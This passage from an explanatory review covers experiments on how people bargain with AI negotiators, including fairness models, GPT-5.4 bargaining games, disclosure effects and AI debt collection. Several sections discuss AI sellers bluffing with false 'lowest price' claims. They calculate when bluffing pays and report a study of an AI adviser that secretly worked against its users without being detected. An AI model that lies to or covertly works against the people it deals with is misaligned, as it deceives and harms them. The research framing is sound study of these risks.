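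In the earlier example of an agent that demands 8 points, people accepted half the time. If there are 10 points to divide, the formula predicts this result when half of the people have an α above one third. A simulated partner with an α of 0 would accept every time, so an agent trained with it would not learn to offer more.

The formula covers only dissatisfaction with the split. Its result doesn't depend on whether the proposer is polite or insulting, or on whether the proposer's claims are true. It also doesn't specify how to count a machine's points. Some people might not mind a program getting 6 more points than they do, because the program has no use for points.

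### Offer, claim or machine?

Suppose an AI seller asks $50 for a bottle of cologne and says this is its lowest price, and the customer leaves. The customer may have found $50 too much, disbelieved the claim, or not wanted to deal with a machine. A lower price could win back someone who left over the price. Someone who doubts the claim needs evidence, such as an invoice, but neither evidence nor a lower price would do much for a customer who avoids machines.

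Experiments can separate distrust of machines from distrust of a particular claim. To measure distrust of machines, researchers have to keep the offer and its wording the same and change only whether people believe the sender is an AI or a human. To measure distrust of a claim, they have to make the same offer with and without the claim. Comparing an AI negotiator with a human one doesn't isolate either kind of distrust, because the two usually make different offers in different words.

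Most people who walked away from the Facebook agents in 2017 believed they were negotiating with a person, so distrust of machines can explain few of those lost deals. The likeability ratings that Chawla and colleagues collected in 2023 are harder to interpret, because people can dislike an agent for its demands or for the way it writes.

### Bargaining with GPT-5.4

In *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI*, Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026) kept the bargaining very simple, with no messages that could contain a bluff. They had 78 students in Osaka divide 100 points in up to three stages. The first player makes an offer, which the second player can refuse and counter. If the first player refuses the counteroffer, they make a final offer. Each refusal reduces the value of the first player's points by 40% and the second player's by 60%.

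A third of the students bargained with one another. The rest bargained with GPT-5.4, and the researchers told them which model it was. The AI's points had no effect on anyone's pay in one AI group, but could determine what another student earned in the other. Everyone played ten rounds, with roles drawn at random each time. In the table, an "unfair" offer gives the other side less than 50 points.

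| | Person and person | Person and AI | Person and AI whose points could pay another student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average opening offer by people | 41.7 | 38.2 | 38.3 |
| Unfair opening offers that people accepted | 85.3% | 86.0% | 97.6% |
| Rounds without a deal | 8.5% | 1.9% | 0% |

People were less generous to the AI than to one another. They proposed an equal split in 27 of 130 opening offers to a person, but in only 9 of 130 to the AI whose points paid nobody. But they accepted unfair offers from that AI about as often as from a person. This is some evidence against a general distrust of machines, at least among these students, most of whom use ChatGPT regularly.

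This is a mild test because GPT-5.4 offered 40 points in 253 of its 260 openings. An agent trained for profit would probably offer less. Yet even 40 points was too little for some students. In the group where the AI's points paid nobody, people refused its opening offer 18 times out of 130. They then asked to keep about 81 points on average, but by then those were worth only 32. All 18 counteroffers would have left the person with less than the offer they had refused. A concern for fairness would explain this, although some students may have misjudged how much they would lose by waiting.

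Acceptance rose to 97.6% when the AI's points could pay another student. The Fehr and Schmidt formula predicts more refusals, if anything, because a person would now be ahead of them instead of a program. Fu and colleagues suggest that people accepted because a refusal could cost another participant money. Some students may also have accepted out of self-interest. To avoid hinting at the behaviour they expected, the researchers told students only that their own pay might depend on "the AI agent's earnings". Students who thought this meant the AI they were dealing with would have expected accepting its offer to increase their own pay.

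Fewer rounds failed with the AI than between people, partly because the AI was easy to bargain with. In the group where nobody was paid for the AI's points, the counteroffer it made after refusing an opening offer gave the person 58 points on average.

Earlier experiments give mixed evidence on whether people object to machines as such. In their review, Fu and colleagues describe a 2022 study by Erlei and colleagues in which many responders preferred a human opponent even when this cost them money. Ozkes and colleagues (2024) found little overall difference in how people treated human and algorithmic opponents in single ultimatum games. These results are compatible, since someone may choose a human opponent and still judge a machine's offers by the same standard.

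### High demands and expert ratings

Kwon, Hae and colleagues (2025), in *ASTRA*, built an agent that bargains over camping supplies by opening high and conceding gradually. It generates possible offers with a mathematical solver. A language model playing the partner estimates how likely the partner is to accept each one, and the agent chooses by combining that estimate with a judgement of how well the offer fits its strategy.

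Against a simulated partner, the agent earned 24.3 points per deal, compared with 20.8 for a version without these additions. But 16% of its negotiations ended without a deal, compared with 4% for the simpler version, and when those failures were included, the gap in average score was only 1.1 points. With a partner instructed to be fair, the walkaway rate was 35%. In these simulations, it was the agent that walked away, after the partner refused to concede.

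Kwon and colleagues had six bargaining experts each rate 50 replies from the simulations on how well they advanced the sender's interests. On a four-point scale, the agent's replies averaged 2.91 and its simulated partner's 1.98. The experts judged the offers from the agent's side and never had to accept or refuse one, so their ratings cannot show whether a person negotiating with the agent would have kept going. Kwon and colleagues call direct negotiations with people a crucial next step.

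A refusal may do an agent little harm if it can make another offer. Qian and Zhu (2026) compared how 216 people, several language models, and programs that calculate probabilities played bargaining games with several players. These programs made aggressive proposals that other players often rejected, but they still gained the most. However, each kind of player bargained only with its own kind, so people never had the chance to become angry at the programs' proposals.

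### Telling people that they face a machine

*Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2025) describes an online experiment in which 3,552 people played short two-player games that measured fairness, trust and cooperation. In some games, ChatGPT made the other player's decision, but that player's earnings still depended on the result. Participants were less fair, less trusting and less cooperative in these games.

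*Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (PsyPost, 2026) reports that players became less trusting only when they knew ChatGPT was involved, and that those who were unsure whether they faced a person or a machine behaved as they did with a person. Tests in which people don't know what they are dealing with may therefore overestimate how well an agent will do once it has to identify itself. The games did not involve haggling, so they can't show how large the difference would be in a negotiation.

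Luo and colleagues (2019) studied AI callers that offered borrowers an attractive loan renewal. According to *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), AI callers that did not disclose that they were AI sold as much as proficient human callers. When they disclosed this at the start of the sales conversation, their success rate fell by 80%, to about a fifth of the rate without disclosure.

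The loan was equally attractive in both cases, so dislike of the offer can't explain the drop. Customers also rated the caller as less knowledgeable and less empathetic after the disclosure. This is the clearest evidence that distrust of machines can by itself lose a deal. But the study predates ChatGPT, and people who now use chatbots every day may react less strongly. A cold call is also easier to end than a laboratory game, and some customers may have lost interest before they heard the terms.

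### Debt collection by machine

Choi and colleagues studied callers who made a harder request, pressing people to repay overdue debts to a Chinese online lender. The two sides have little to negotiate at first, but callers try to get a promise to pay, and borrowers can refuse by not paying. The AI callers could understand speech, answer questions and warn of the consequences of default.

The lender assigned some newly overdue debts at random. Half of these borrowers heard from AI callers until the fifth day and from people after that. The other half heard only from people. All of them still owed more than 300 yuan, or about $42. The researchers compared how much of the overdue amount the lender recovered:

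| Days overdue | Shortfall in the group first called by AI |
|---|---|
| 5 | 12 percentage points |
| 10 | 2 points |
| 30 | 0.8 points |

The remaining 0.8-point gap barely shrank over the next 11 months. By contrast, when borrowers first heard from an inexperienced human caller, or on a weekend, repayments caught up within days.

Part of the early gap arose because human callers made nearly one more call per day than the AI did. To allow for this, the researchers compared only the first call each borrower answered. Borrowers were no more likely to hang up within ten seconds on the AI than on a human, but their conversations with the AI were 31 seconds shorter. The share who promised to pay was 21 percentage points lower with the AI than with a human caller, and the share who paid the same day was 18 points lower. Borrowers were also less likely to keep a promise made to the AI.

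Choi and colleagues think that a promise to a machine may feel less binding, and that breaking one is less embarrassing. That would differ from distrust, because a borrower can believe the machine and still feel no duty towards it. The AI may also have been worse at conversation. A 2021 upgrade, mainly to its speech recognition, added about 3 percentage points to the amount recovered by day 5. The experiment compared callers without measuring what borrowers believed about them, so it can't show how much of the gap each explanation accounts for.

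A second comparison used the lender's rule that debts of up to 300 yuan stay with AI callers permanently. After about a month, AI callers had recovered 9 percentage points less on debts just below this limit than human callers had on debts just above it. The gap was still around 5 points after a year, so an agent that loses a customer's cooperation early may not regain it by calling again.

### Meeting the same agent again

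The borrowers first called by AI were also 1 to 2 percentage points more likely to be late on their bills in each of the next 12 months than borrowers called only by people. A test that ended with the first repayment would have missed this difference.

Bluffing is also riskier when a seller deals with the same customer repeatedly. Suppose a seller gains 5 points per sale by bargaining honestly and 6 by bluffing, and a customer who catches the bluff completes that purchase but never returns. If the customer would otherwise buy twice, bluffing gains more on average as long as the chance of being caught each time is below one third. If they would buy ten times, bluffing gains less even at a 5% chance, because the bluffing seller makes about eight sales on average and gains 48 points, while the honest seller makes ten and gains 50.

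Most of the training described so far scores each negotiation separately, so the lost sales don't affect what the agent learns. It would bluff in both cases, because bluffing earns 6 points instead of 5. To learn restraint, it needs a simulated customer who remembers earlier deals and a score that covers the whole series of deals.

Laboratory games with several rounds don't always let a negotiator build a relationship. Fu and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 a record of the current round but not of earlier ones, so it couldn't do this. They also describe a repeated ultimatum game by Borthakur and colleagues (2025), in which people refused unfavourable offers from an AI more often than similar offers from people, but refused favourable offers less often when they came from an AI. This looks more like a greater willingness to take an AI's money and punish its unfavourable offers than like general distrust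 of machines.

### Catching the agent in a lie

No study appears to have measured what people do after they find out that an AI negotiator has lied to them. The nearest evidence, which is weak, comes from students who played against Efstathiou's dishonest trading agent. Most of them suspected it of lying, but they did not clearly accept fewer of its offers. They had only their own suspicions, and the stakes were low.

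People may often fail to notice that an AI is deceiving them. Voo (2026) ran a role-playing experiment on a corporate negotiation with 43 participants, some of whom had an AI adviser that was secretly working against them. Those who asked it for advice consistently failed to detect the deception. The AI was advising them, though, so the result may not apply to people bargaining against one.

A customer who discovers that an AI seller lied might only stop believing its claims, which would make further bluffs useless without affecting honest offers. An angry customer might refuse even a good price. The lie could also damage trust in other AI sellers or in the company behind this one. The kind of lie probably matters too, since the business students surveyed in the 1990s accepted bluffs about a negotiator's limits far more readily than false statements of fact.

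A fairly simple experiment could distinguish these reactions. After a first purchase, researchers could show half of the customers proof that the AI seller's "lowest price" was false, then give everyone the same second offer. If the informed customers refused it more often, the seller would have lost sales because of the lie rather than the terms of the offer. Repeating the test with a human seller would show whether people punish machines more harshly for lying.

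Without such measurements, developers have to guess how a simulated customer should react. Wang and colleagues, for example, set a fixed loss of trust for a false claim of "lowest price", but real customers might lose far more trust than that.

### When people trust the machine more

Some people bargain less hard with a machine than with a person. In experiments by Shen and Jin (2024), which Fu and colleagues summarise, participants imagined negotiating a price as consumers. They adjusted their counteroffers less when an algorithm made the offer than when a person did, because they considered the algorithm's offer more accurate and better informed. The effect was strongest among people from poorer backgrounds.

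This kind of trust keeps people negotiating but can cost them money. An algorithm's asking price may reflect good information about what the product is worth, or only what the agent has learned people will accept. If people treat both as a neutral estimate, a high opening price will work better for a machine than for a human seller. But the participants were responding to imagined situations, and might haggle harder with their own money.

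Sondern and colleagues (2025) found the opposite attitude in imagined job negotiations. Participants expected to trust an AI less than a person and to be less satisfied with the experience, and giving the AI an avatar did not remove the difference. Job applicants may care more about their relationship with a future employer than shoppers care about their relationship with a seller.

*An Adaptive Emotion-Aware Strategy for Human-Agent Negotiation* (2025) studied actual bargaining between 28 people and a humanoid robot, which they could hardly have mistaken for a person. A version of the robot's software that adapted its offers to people's emotions and earlier moves scored higher than a simpler version, reached agreements faster and left people no less satisfied. People also thought it understood their preferences better. A machine can therefore gain more without annoying people, at least when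 it finds deals that suit them. Because the study compared two versions of a machine, it does not show how people would have treated a human negotiator.

Voo reports an agreement rate of 95.7% when an AI replaced a human negotiator, so the participants were evidently willing to deal with it. But the AI could be manipulated, so some people may have stayed because they were getting a good deal.

### Bringing one's own AI

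A person who dislikes haggling can leave it to another AI. In the games studied by Dvorak and colleagues, participants who could let ChatGPT decide for them did so about 40% of the time. PsyPost reports that they were especially willing when the other player would not find out. People who react badly to a partner's use of AI may therefore want to use it secretly themselves.

An AI buyer doesn't react angrily to a poor offer unless its instructions or training make it do so, so it may keep negotiating under pressure that would make a person walk away. It may also be too generous. *How Does AI Distribute the Pie*, a study of language models in the ultimatum game, found that some models offered the other side more than half of the money. Many models also have the weaknesses that AI sellers learn to exploit in training, such as accepting the first offer.

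A person can use the AI only for advice and make the final decision themselves. In Voo's experiment, negotiations with a supportive assistant were 13.5% more efficient than those with one that secretly worked against its user. The hostile assistant also significantly reduced the chance of success. A buyer advised by such an assistant could walk away from a good offer and blame the seller, even if the seller had been honest.
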